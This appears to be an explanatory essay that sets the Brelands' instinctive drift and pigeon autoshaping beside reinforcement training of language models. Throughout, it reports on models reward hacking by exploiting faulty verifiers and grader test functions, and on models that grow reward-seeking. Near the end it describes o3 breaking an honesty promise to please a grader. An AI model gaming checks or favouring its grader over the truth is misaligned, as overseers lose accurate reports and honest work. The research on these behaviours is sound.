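Zhang could predict before training began on which problems it would reward suspect programs. He sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of suspect programs that training later rewarded on the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of these rewards.

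The same kind of sample can show which words or formats receive more reward than they should. A developer can score responses with both the usual verifier and a more reliable one, then look for features that only the usual one favours. The conditional advantage and frequency of these features give some idea of which are urgent. There may be no correct verifier for style, but OpenAI's method of comparing responses to the same task still works.

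Checking a verifier only before training isn't enough, because the model's responses change during training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. A short trial run can miss the problem. In one study they describe, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two.

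Developers should also test the model under prompts it wasn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could exploit by supplying its own test function. After training, the model used this exploit in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. An instruction like the one OpenAI gave Codex may therefore do little to stop a habit that training has established, and OpenAI doesn't report how well its instruction worked.

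Zhao and colleagues had more success with a KL penalty applied only to the model's responses without a system prompt. It cut the cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and accuracy under the training prompt still rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, almost as much as without the penalty. A standard KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. Both penalties relied on a frozen copy of the model that never cheated. If the copy already had the habit, as GPT-5.5 might have after learning from examples full of goblins, the penalty would help preserve it.

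## The Brelands' raccoons and pigs: trained behaviour that gave way to instinct

OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins because doing so raised their score. Keller and Marian Breland, two American animal trainers, instead saw animals develop habits that delayed their food or lost it altogether.

The Brelands, former graduate students of Skinner, founded Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947 and used his methods to train animals for zoos, trade fairs, television and shop displays. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) reported training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. They still thought that laboratory methods worked outside the laboratory, but they had also had many similar failures.

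### Tricks that went wrong

The Brelands wanted a tame raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a piggy-bank display. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food, but when they added the box, it had trouble letting go of the coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it in. Then they required two coins for each reward, and the raccoon spent seconds or minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food, but it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

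Pigs had the similar task of carrying large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five for one reward. At first they did it quickly and neatly, but over weeks or months one pig after another slowed down in the same way. Each would run eagerly to fetch a coin, then repeatedly drop it on the way back, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. The Brelands thought the pig might not be hungry enough, but the habit grew stronger even when they made the pig much hungrier. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food in a day.

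In one of several acts with chickens, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule, which rolled down a slide. One or two pecks knocked the capsule out to the customer and earned the chicken food. About a fifth of the chickens failed at this. After a few successes they began dragging capsules back into the cage and pounding them on the floor, and some did this with more than half of their capsules. The problem hardly ever appeared while the capsules lay still, but began once they started to roll.

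Other chickens pulled a loop to swing a toy baseball bat, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept them away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, chickens that knew the trick well jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking at it. They had never touched the ball before, so pecking it had never earned them food.

The simplest task was to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the chickens began to scratch at it, and they scratched more persistently the longer they had to stand there. A bird might make over 10,000 of these useless movements in a three-hour working day.

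The Brelands recognised these habits as part of how each species naturally gets food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat and hammer seed pods and insects. Pigs root in the soil. Rubbing and washing may help a raccoon remove a crayfish's shell. The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for this change, in which trained behaviour gives way to species-typical behaviour that delays or forfeits the reward.

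### Why these cases troubled reinforcement theory

The scratching chickens were the least troublesome case. They lost no food by scratching, because they only had to stay on the platform, so the Brelands conceded that Skinner's chance-pairing explanation might apply to them.

Reinforcement doesn't explain the pigs' rooting. Food did eventually follow the rooting, but it came much sooner when a pig carried the coin, so reinforcement should have favoured carrying. Practice should have made the pigs more efficient, as it did Thorndike's cats, but they got worse. Psychologists generally expected animals to settle on the easiest way of getting a reward, but rooting took more effort than carrying. Hunger should also have made the pigs hurry.

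Breland and Breland blamed three assumptions that they thought psychologists had made without noticing: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally easily. Thorndike had doubted the first and third fifty years earlier.

Many biologists and psychologists welcomed the paper. Some of Skinner's followers thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. In a 2001 interview reproduced by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner "took it that way himself at first", though he and the Brelands later made up. She said the Brelands had only wanted people to look at the animals again. They also wrote in the paper that they did not intend to disparage conditioning techniques.

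The Brelands' evidence is anecdotal. They picked their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures, and they don't report how many pigs they trained or how many went wrong. Their figures are also loose. They say a fifth of the chickens failed with the capsules, but elsewhere they say "most" grabbed at capsules once these began to roll. They also matched each habit to an instinct after seeing it. The repeated failures with pigs are hard to attribute to one odd animal, but nobody had tested whether a pig would root at a coin that had nothing to do with food. Psychologists had to go back to the laboratory to make that kind of comparison.

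### Pecking at a light that signals food

The first important result, autoshaping, came from an attempt to save work. Experimenters normally had to teach a pigeon to peck a lighted key by rewarding closer and closer approximations. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins instead lit the key for a while and then gave the bird food, whatever it did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most started between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons did not reliably start pecking when the light came after the food or was unrelated to it.

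Accidental reinforcement can't explain the first peck, because a bird must peck before a peck can be reinforced. It also poorly explains the timing of later pecks. In *The effect of redundant contextual stimuli on autoshaping the pigeon's keypeck*, Wasserman (1973) lit a key for eight seconds before each feeding. Four of his six pigeons pecked most in the first two seconds, whereas accidental reinforcement should favour pecks just before the food arrives.

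Wasserman also found that the signal has to be confined to one spot. When he kept the chamber dark between trials, the key lit up the whole box, and only one bird pecked it during the first week. The others noticed the light, but they bobbed their heads in a corner or swayed in front of the feeder, rather like Skinner's pigeons. Once he left a lamp on, so that only the key changed, the other five pecked at it within two sessions.

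### Pecking that cancels the food

Autoshaped pecking costs a pigeon nothing, unlike a pig's rooting. Williams and Williams (1969) added a cost. Their key lit up for six seconds before food, but if the bird pecked it, the food didn't come. Psychologists call this *omission training*. The ten pigeons that had this rule from the start all began pecking anyway, and nine of them kept it up. Other birds, which had previously earned food by pecking, went on for more than 1,000 trials under the new rule. (An earlier experimenter, Sheffield, had found the same with salivation. His dog Vicki kept salivating at a signal through 800 trials in which doing so cancelled her food.)

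In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key, on which pecks cancelled the food, with a white key, on which pecks made no difference, and matched how often food followed each. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they didn't stop pecking the red key. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), the same researchers offered a reason. Rewards for pecking changed the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones, which the researchers thought came directly from the pigeon's normal way of feeding.

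A more direct test replaced some of the food with electric shock. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one colour of light signalled food and another signalled shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. The pigeons cancelled the food and let the shocks arrive, the opposite of what they would have done if they were pecking for the consequences.

A later study by Sanabria and colleagues, discussed in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), found less persistent pecking, which fell to about the level that remains after ordinary extinction. The procedures differed slightly, since a peck turned the light off in the original experiment but not in the later one. Individual birds may differ too. One of Williams and Williams's pigeons learned to hold back and collected more than 90% of its food.

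### Treating a coin as food

Omission training suggests what went wrong with the pigs. The coin reliably came before food, much like the lighted key, although the Brelands thought of it as something the pig used to earn food. Each successful delivery paired the coin with food again. On the Pavlovian account, these pairings made the coin evoke feeding behaviour, which interfered with later deliveries. A trainer can't easily avoid such pairings, because in any operant task the animal acts on or near something and the reward follows.

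If so, the form of the misbehaviour should depend on the reward, and there is evidence that it does. Peterson and colleagues slid a lever into a rat's box for 15 seconds before each reward, whatever the rat did. Rats licked and gnawed the lever when it signalled food, but mostly sniffed and pawed it when it signalled pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, a summary of a 1973 experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, pigeons gave short, sharp pecks at a key that signalled food, and their pecks at one that signalled water resembled drinking.

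In 1978, Boakes and colleagues recreated the Brelands' piggy bank task in the laboratory with rats. Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior* describes how the rats carried ball bearings and exchanged each one for food or water. They took longer to hand over a bearing when working for food, and were slower with nylon bearings than with metal ones. The task was the same for both rewards, so the difficulty of carrying a small ball can't explain the difference between food and water. Rats may find it easier to treat a ball as something to eat than as something to drink.

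Strict stimulus substitution fits the Brelands' porpoises and whales well enough, since some of them swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were working with. It fits the raccoon and the pigs less well, because the raccoon didn't try to eat its coins and the pigs tossed theirs in the air. Brown and Jenkins had a similar doubt about whether it explained their pigeons' behaviour, because the birds explored the area around the key before they first pecked it, with movements that didn't resemble eating grain.

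Staddon and Simmelhag had already counted instinctive drift and autoshaping among the anomalies that their theory could explain. William Timberlake, who had studied pigeons given free food with Lucas, developed a broader account. According to Arnet's *William Timberlake*, it treats behaviour as an evolved system organised in a hierarchy. Feeding, for example, includes searching for food, catching or digging it up, handling it and eating it, and each of these includes several movements. Training engages part of a system that already exists, and the kind of signal helps determine which part. Timberlake called this the *behaviour systems* approach and saw it as combining the biologist's interest in evolution with the psychologist's interest in learning.

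On this view, the raccoon was treating the coins as prey it had caught but not yet cleaned, and a capsule rolling down a slide gave a chicken much more to chase than one lying still. The type of signal also affects how rats behave. In an experiment by Cleland and Davey, rats approached a light that came before food, but when the signal was a clicking sound, which gives a rat little to act on, they went to the food cup instead.

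Timberlake's earlier work with James Allison suggests another possibility, that rooting is itself rewarding. They argued that any activity can reinforce another if the animal gets less of it than it would freely choose. They found, for instance, that rats would drink more of a sweeter solution to get access to a weaker one that they normally drank less of. A performing pig presumably gets few chances to root. This would answer the Brelands' complaint that nothing rewarded the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain why the pigs took weeks to start, or why hunger made them worse. The Pavlovian account explains the delay better, because a hungry pig has no reason to be attracted to a coin that has never come before food.

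### A model of two competing tendencies

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) presents a small mathematical model of this conflict. Standard reinforcement learning theory did not account for the conflict, because it treats all actions alike until they lead to different rewards.

The model covers a pigeon in omission training. On each trial the bird either withholds its peck and gets food (a reward of 1), or pecks and gets nothing (0). It learns three numbers, all starting at 0. One is the value of withholding, q_N, another is the value of pecking, q_G, and the third is v, the average reward when the light comes on. After each trial, v changes by

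η × (reward − v)

where η is the learning rate. The value of the action that the bird chose changes by the same rule. If only learned values mattered, then

chance of withholding = σ(μ × (q_N − q_G))

Here σ is the squeezing function from the reward model's training loss, and μ sets how strongly the bird favours the better action. When μ is 5, a bird that has learned the true values (1 and 0) withholds about 99% of the time.

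Dayan and colleagues then added an innate pull towards pecking. Its strength is v, so the light attracts the bird more if food usually follows it. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, divides control between this pull and the learned values:

chance of withholding = σ(μ × [(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

The bird gets food only when it withholds, so in the long run v equals the chance of withholding. Solving the equation with that condition gives the middle column of the table. The last column assumes that greater hunger doubles the value of food, a case Dayan and colleagues did not calculate.

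| Weight of the innate pull (ω) | Trials on which the bird withholds and gets food | The same, if food is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 34% |

At a weight of 0.8, the bird loses most of its food even though it has learned that pecking brings none. It never pecks every time, because food would then stop coming, v would fall and the light would lose its attraction. The last column also suggests why a hungrier pig might root more. Hunger strengthens both tendencies, so it increases the advantage of whichever is already stronger. When the innate pull is weak, a hungrier bird does better.

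The model doesn't reproduce the pigs' weeks of good work before the trouble started, because if the weight is fixed, the attraction of the light grows about as quickly as the learned values do. Dayan and colleagues suggest that a newly trained animal plans, so it takes into account that rooting will delay its food, but with practice it comes to act from habit, without considering consequences. Habits may be easier for an innate tendency to override. The researchers proposed testing this in animals with damage to the brain areas that support either planning or habit.

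They also point out that the same conflict appears in behaviour other than pecking. Chicks in one experiment couldn't learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it. Dogs that saw food behind a fence ran around the fence if the experimenter released them far enough away, but if he released them close to the food, they ran straight at it and got stuck. Lesaint and colleagues note that many people also find it hard to learn to get a reward by doing nothing.

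### Giving the instinct a harmless target

Williams and Williams saved most of the food by lighting a second key at the same time as the first. Pecks at the second key had no effect. The pigeons still pecked, but they came to favour the harmless key. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without any signal, the birds soon switched, so they could learn where to peck even though they couldn't easily stop pecking.

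The harmless key drew pecks away from the key that cancelled the food only if it, too, predicted food. A key that stayed lit all the time drew pecks when it was the only one available, but it didn't draw them away from the key that cancelled the food.

Lesaint and colleagues reproduced these results with a model that extends the one by Dayan and colleagues. One part of the model plans ahead, and the other attaches value to individual objects, such as a key or the feeder. The harmless key becomes more attractive because food follows it whether or not the bird pecks, while the other key loses some of its value every time a peck cancels the food. By changing mainly the balance between the two parts, they could also reproduce the persistent pecking that Williams and Williams saw and the weaker pecking in the later study. They tuned the model by hand to match the general pattern, so this shows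 only that differences between birds could explain the conflicting results.

The Brelands treated their chickens similarly. They put the cage back around the chicken that played baseball. They gave the chickens that wouldn't stand still on the platform a new act, in which the chicken pulled a loop to start a four-note tune and then scratched for 15 seconds. To the audience, it appeared to be dancing to a jukebox.

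## Whether fine-tuned language models drift back to pretrained habits

The Brelands' pigs rooted more and more, although carrying the coins would have brought food sooner. In a language model, the equivalent would be a behaviour from pretraining that becomes more common as reward training continues, even though it lowers the reward. Several other things can look like this.

| What happens | Where the behaviour comes from | Reward as it grows |
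|---|---|---|
| Instinctive drift | Pretraining | Falls, while training on that reward continues |
| Reward hacking | Anywhere | Rises |
| Forgetting | Pretraining or earlier fine-tuning | No longer part of training |
| Learned habit that misfires | Reward training | Rises in training, but the habit does harm elsewhere |

A falling test score doesn't show whether a model has drifted back to a pretrained habit or is reward hacking. The models that wrote imitation Python to satisfy a faulty verifier were using a pretrained habit that ruined their arithmetic, but this was reward hacking because it earned the full reward. Reward hacking also occurred in a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, where a model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% because training raised a flawed score instead of the number of right answers.

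### Why the update should work against drift

Pretraining sets the probabilities a language model starts with, and the policy gradient then updates them according to how the model's responses score. The gradient contains nothing like the innate pull towards pecking in Dayan and colleagues' model of pigeons.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what GRPO does to any feature of a response, such as a phrase or a type of step. Suppose n of G responses to a prompt succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The push on the feature is then proportional to

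k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If four of eight responses succeed, and an old habit appears in one success and three failures, the habit's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. Because this difference is negative, training makes the habit rarer, however common it was in pretraining.

The formula leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and chance can still push a single run the wrong way. GRPO can also reinforce steps that merely accompany success, but this problem is worse in rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful responses, including any useless steps in them. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid steps than GRPO did.

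Something like drift could still arise from a KL penalty, from what the model learns on other tasks, from later fine-tuning, or in long contexts unlike the training data.

### The pull of a KL penalty

A KL penalty does pull the model towards the frozen copy. Suppose the copy shows an old habit 90% of the time, and the habit earns a reward of 0 while the alternative earns 1. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the best policy chooses the alternative with odds of (0.1/0.9) × exp(1/0.5), or about 0.82 to 1, so it still shows the habit 55% of the time. If an earlier stage without a penalty had cut the habit to 5%, adding the penalty would bring it back to 55%, and the average reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.45.

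This would fit the definition of drift, but only because the developer had included similarity to the copy in the goal. Doubling the reward would also cut the habit to 14% (if the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards), whereas making the pigs hungrier made their rooting worse.

In practice, the penalty seems to preserve old habits more than it revives them. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on public mathematics datasets whose solutions had recognisable formats. They then rewarded correct answers to school word problems from GSM8K, using PPO, a relative of GRPO that learns its baseline with a second network. With a weak penalty, a 150-million-parameter model soon wrote almost all its answers as short programs, the format of the TinyGSM dataset. With a penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in plain language, and its accuracy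 on a single attempt was about the same.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that any limit on how far a model may move from human language also limits its expected reward. The expected reward is highest when the model is certain to give the most likely answer, but human language always leaves other answers possible, so moving towards certainty takes the model further from it. The proof doesn't show how much a given limit reduces the reward, and the reduction could be tiny.

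### Habits that pay on most problems

Training can also strengthen a habit on problems where it lowers the reward, because the habit raises the reward on others. Suppose a habit earns one point more than the alternative on 90% of prompts and one point less on the rest. If a single weight controlled the habit everywhere, the average push on that weight would be 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the habit would grow even on the 10% of prompts where it lowers the reward. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way to prompts where the Nerdy reward didn't apply.

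Models can sometimes match their style of reasoning to the problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that had already learned more than one style. Problems that suited a "forward" style made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set. Accuracy became nearly perfect with all three mixtures, and the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. Forward reasoning became more common because it suited more of the problems.

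Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues report a case that looks more like drift. They pretrained a model on TinyGSM and on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, a dataset with a different code format. Before reward training, 62% of the model's answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the TinyGSM format, but reward training shifted the model to the TinyGSM format. They then pretrained another model with eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1. It started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, yet reward training shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell.

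That accuracy was measured on test questions, but drift requires the training reward to fall. OpenMathInstruct1 draws on the GSM8K training problems, which also supplied the questions for reward training. After eight passes over the dataset, the model may have done better with its format on those questions than on new ones, in which case it was earning more reward. In most of the other runs, the most accurate format became dominant.

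### Can reward training go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about how much reward training adds to the abilities of the base model (the model before fine-tuning). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when k was large. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly makes models more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

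Abdulsalam and colleagues found a clear exception. They pretrained a small model to replace strings of letters step by step. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. They then rewarded the model for shrinking long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary solution to the harder problems. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several steps into one.

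They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where the step-by-step solution was too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. So reward can select only among steps the model sometimes takes, but training can combine those steps into solutions that the base model practically never writes.

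Learning something new can also take a model further from its pretrained habits. Sullivan and Koller trained versions of three small base models on GSM8K, some with rewards for right answers and others with worked examples. They measured how readable the reasoning was by showing parts of it to other language models, without the question, and having them guess the answer it was leading to. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after training on examples, even when versions with similar accuracy were compared. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally readable after either kind of training.

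These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one dataset. Still, because the reward did not depend on the wording of the reasoning, Llama and Gemma could move away from ordinary language, which is the opposite of drifting back to pretrained habits.

### "Elasticity" and later fine-tuning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence that models return to pretrained behaviour, a tendency it calls *elasticity*. It compares the large pretraining dataset to a stiff spring and the small fine-tuning dataset to a looser spring joined end to end with it, which stretches more when the pair is pulled. According to the paper's theory, if the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as much as its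 fit to the pretraining data. But the theory describes a model fitted to all the data together, whereas later fine-tuning normally uses only the new data.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

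In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). They take this as a sign that going back is easier than going forward. However, the two directions used different target texts, and the earlier version's text may have been easier to predict.

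The rapid loss of safe behaviour in these studies is closer to forgetting or retraining, and it is not instinctive drift. The researchers replaced the original training with examples of the opposite behaviour, while the Brelands kept rewarding the pigs for the same trick. The loss still matters a great deal to developers.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that the effect works in both directions. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal quickly when trained on harmless answers. The paper's theory splits each update into a "driving force" from the new examples and a "rebound force" that opposes the model's current behaviour. The rebound is stronger when the behaviour is narrow, as when a model always refuses in the same words. But the two forces cancel if the new examples match what the model already writes, so the theory doesn't predict that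 a model will revert by itself.

After safety training, Huang and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions unrelated to safety. The models became less safe, and did so faster if their safety training had been narrow. The models had also been trained on Alpaca before the safety training, so what looks like a spontaneous return to pretrained behaviour may be a return to that earlier stage.

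When Huang and colleagues repeated the original training, models that had received more of it the first time relearned faster, even when they started from similar scores. A model can therefore behave much as it did before fine-tuning without having returned to the same internal state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that new examples far from the model's current predictions do the most to bring old behaviour back. All this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what happens while a reward continues.

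### Agents that carry on with the old task

Reward training corrects a model only in the situations that its rollouts reach. A long, unfamiliar context could therefore bring out an older habit that never came up during that training. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in agents that act in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop.

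Researchers took recorded situations and replaced the task with one that made the recorded next action wrong, keeping the history and current observation the same. On a shopping page, for example, the new task might ask for a red item when the recorded action was to choose blue. They then measured how often Qwen3-4B still chose the recorded action, before and after 200 updates with GRPO.

| Environment | Before reward training | After | After training with swapped tasks |
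|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.37% | 12.55% | 8.57% |
| Science laboratory | 0.48% | 2.56% | 1.12% |
| Online shop | 10.00% | 34.77% | 28.37% |

The low starting rates suggest that this is mostly a habit learned in training. During training, the history always belonged to the current task, so a model could often earn its reward by continuing what the history suggested. The habit did harm only when the researchers changed the task, and there was then no reward to correct it. Part of the increase may come from better formatting, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as not matching the recorded action.

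For the last column, they copied some low-scoring responses into prompts with a similar task and made those responses less likely there too. The success rate on unfamiliar types of task also rose, from 46.7% to 59.4% in the household environment and by about 4 points in the other two.

Much stronger models can also rely too heavily on context. When Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced the household task with "xxxx" and allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to ask for clarification, it still acted in 81.3% of its responses. It did so 99.7% of the time when the history suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9% when a choice remained open. This experiment can't show whether the tendency came from pretraining or later training.

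### Choosing a base model and a reward

The Brelands advised trainers to learn an animal's natural behaviour before training it, because instinct could spoil a learned trick. No experiment here clearly shows pretrained habits spoiling a language model's learned behaviour while the reward is still applied. The advice is still useful, because the base model's habits strongly affect what a reward can achieve.

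Before reward training, Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model got the final answer right only 20% of the time, but in another 41% of cases it gave the right answer first and then carried on writing new questions. Reward training raised its score to 79%, and about two thirds of that gain came from learning to stop after answering. A developer who read a few samples from the base model would know this in advance.

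Tests of a pretrained model should cover sequences of skills as well as single skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on about the same number of string-shortening steps, but one saw more of these steps in a row. Only that model learned to combine steps reliably during reward training. Model size also affects the result. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues found that, after the same pretraining, their 150-million-parameter models usually settled on TinyGSM's code, while models with a billion parameters tended to settle on plain language. Developers should therefore sample from the model they plan to train, not a smaller substitute.

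Those samples can show which useful behaviours are missing, as well as which habits the reward would favour by mistake. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacks, so if a useful behaviour never appears in the samples, it makes more sense to train on examples of it first.

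## Whether a language model anticipates its reward

A hungry rat values food before any training, and it runs down an alley partly because it expects to find food there. Amsel's theory of frustration and Hull's concept of incentive motivation both depend on that expectation. A language model's reward score normally doesn't appear in the text it reads, so it isn't obvious that the model could expect a reward, let alone act to get one.

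### Reward as what shapes the model

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a model's policy, but that people shouldn't assume the trained model wants reward. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that delivers reward. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to put the rubbish away. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. Turner argues that it has no particular reason to, because its training has never strengthened decisions made to get the button pressed.

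Simple agents fit this view well. One learned to run to the right through a video game level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Another, in a boat race, went round in circles because that scored points, though it had no concept of a reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training sequences and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They describe agents pursuing unintended goals outside their training environments as a common problem.

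Evolutionary biology offers a more exact way to describe this shaping. The Price equation relates the change in a population's average trait to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reward training, the equivalent of reproductive success is how much more probable an update makes a response. Suppose 20% of a model's responses have some trait, and they succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The average reward is 0.52, so responses with the trait have an average advantage of 0.08. If an update multiplies each response's probability by 1 + 0.5 × its advantage, the trait's share becomes

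0.2 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 0.208

The trait has risen from 20% to 20.8% of responses, whether or not it caused any of the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation with a constructed trait that correlated with an action's quality but was not part of the reward function. The equation tracked the trait's level very closely through repeated GRPO updates. When no action displayed the trait, its level could not change.

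### When training favours thinking about reward

Reasoning about reward is also a trait that training can strengthen. If a model sometimes considers what the tests will check, and those responses score higher, training will make it do so more often. Turner's robot had no such reasoning to strengthen, but a language model may well have some before reward training begins, because its training text probably included a good deal about tests, marking and even reward training.

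Varied training could favor reasoning about the scorer over narrower habits. For example, a shortcut might add 0.3 to the reward on one kind of task, while reasoning about the scorer adds 0.1 on every kind. Suppose the model starts by using the shortcut in 10% of its responses on that kind of task and reasoning about the scorer in 1% of all responses. If a separate weight controls each habit, the initial push on that weight is the habit's benefit times p(1 − p), where p is the habit's starting frequency. Training only on the task where the shortcut works pushes the shortcut by 0.027 and the reasoning by about 0.001. If the developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 kinds of task, the push on the shortcut falls to 0.00027, while the push on the reasoning stays at about 0.001.

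In this example, the reasoning gets the stronger push once there are more than about 27 kinds of task. If the reasoning started at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would be about 270. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model, where more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

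Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. But how fast reward-seeking spreads in a real model depends on how often the model seeks reward at the start of training and how much doing so helps, and both have to be measured.

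### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is any process that scores responses, such as a verifier. If a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader will behave the same as one that follows the developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

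Psychologists have a similar test for rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught rats to press a lever for food and then, after some of them had eaten the food, gave them a drug that made them ill. Those rats pressed less afterwards, even though the lever no longer produced any food and so they couldn't have learned anything new from pressing it. They had been pressing partly because they wanted the food.

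Højmark and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of artificial articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. A second set swapped the preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, then compared the code the copies wrote. The documents described only what graders and users liked, so that the model couldn't just imitate an AI in the text.

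An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. The researchers tested the new version on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

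They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reward training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader against users and the leadership more often as training went on. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, its choices changed much less.

In another experiment, the model was asked to keep a promise to be honest even though breaking it would let the model finish a task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

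| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

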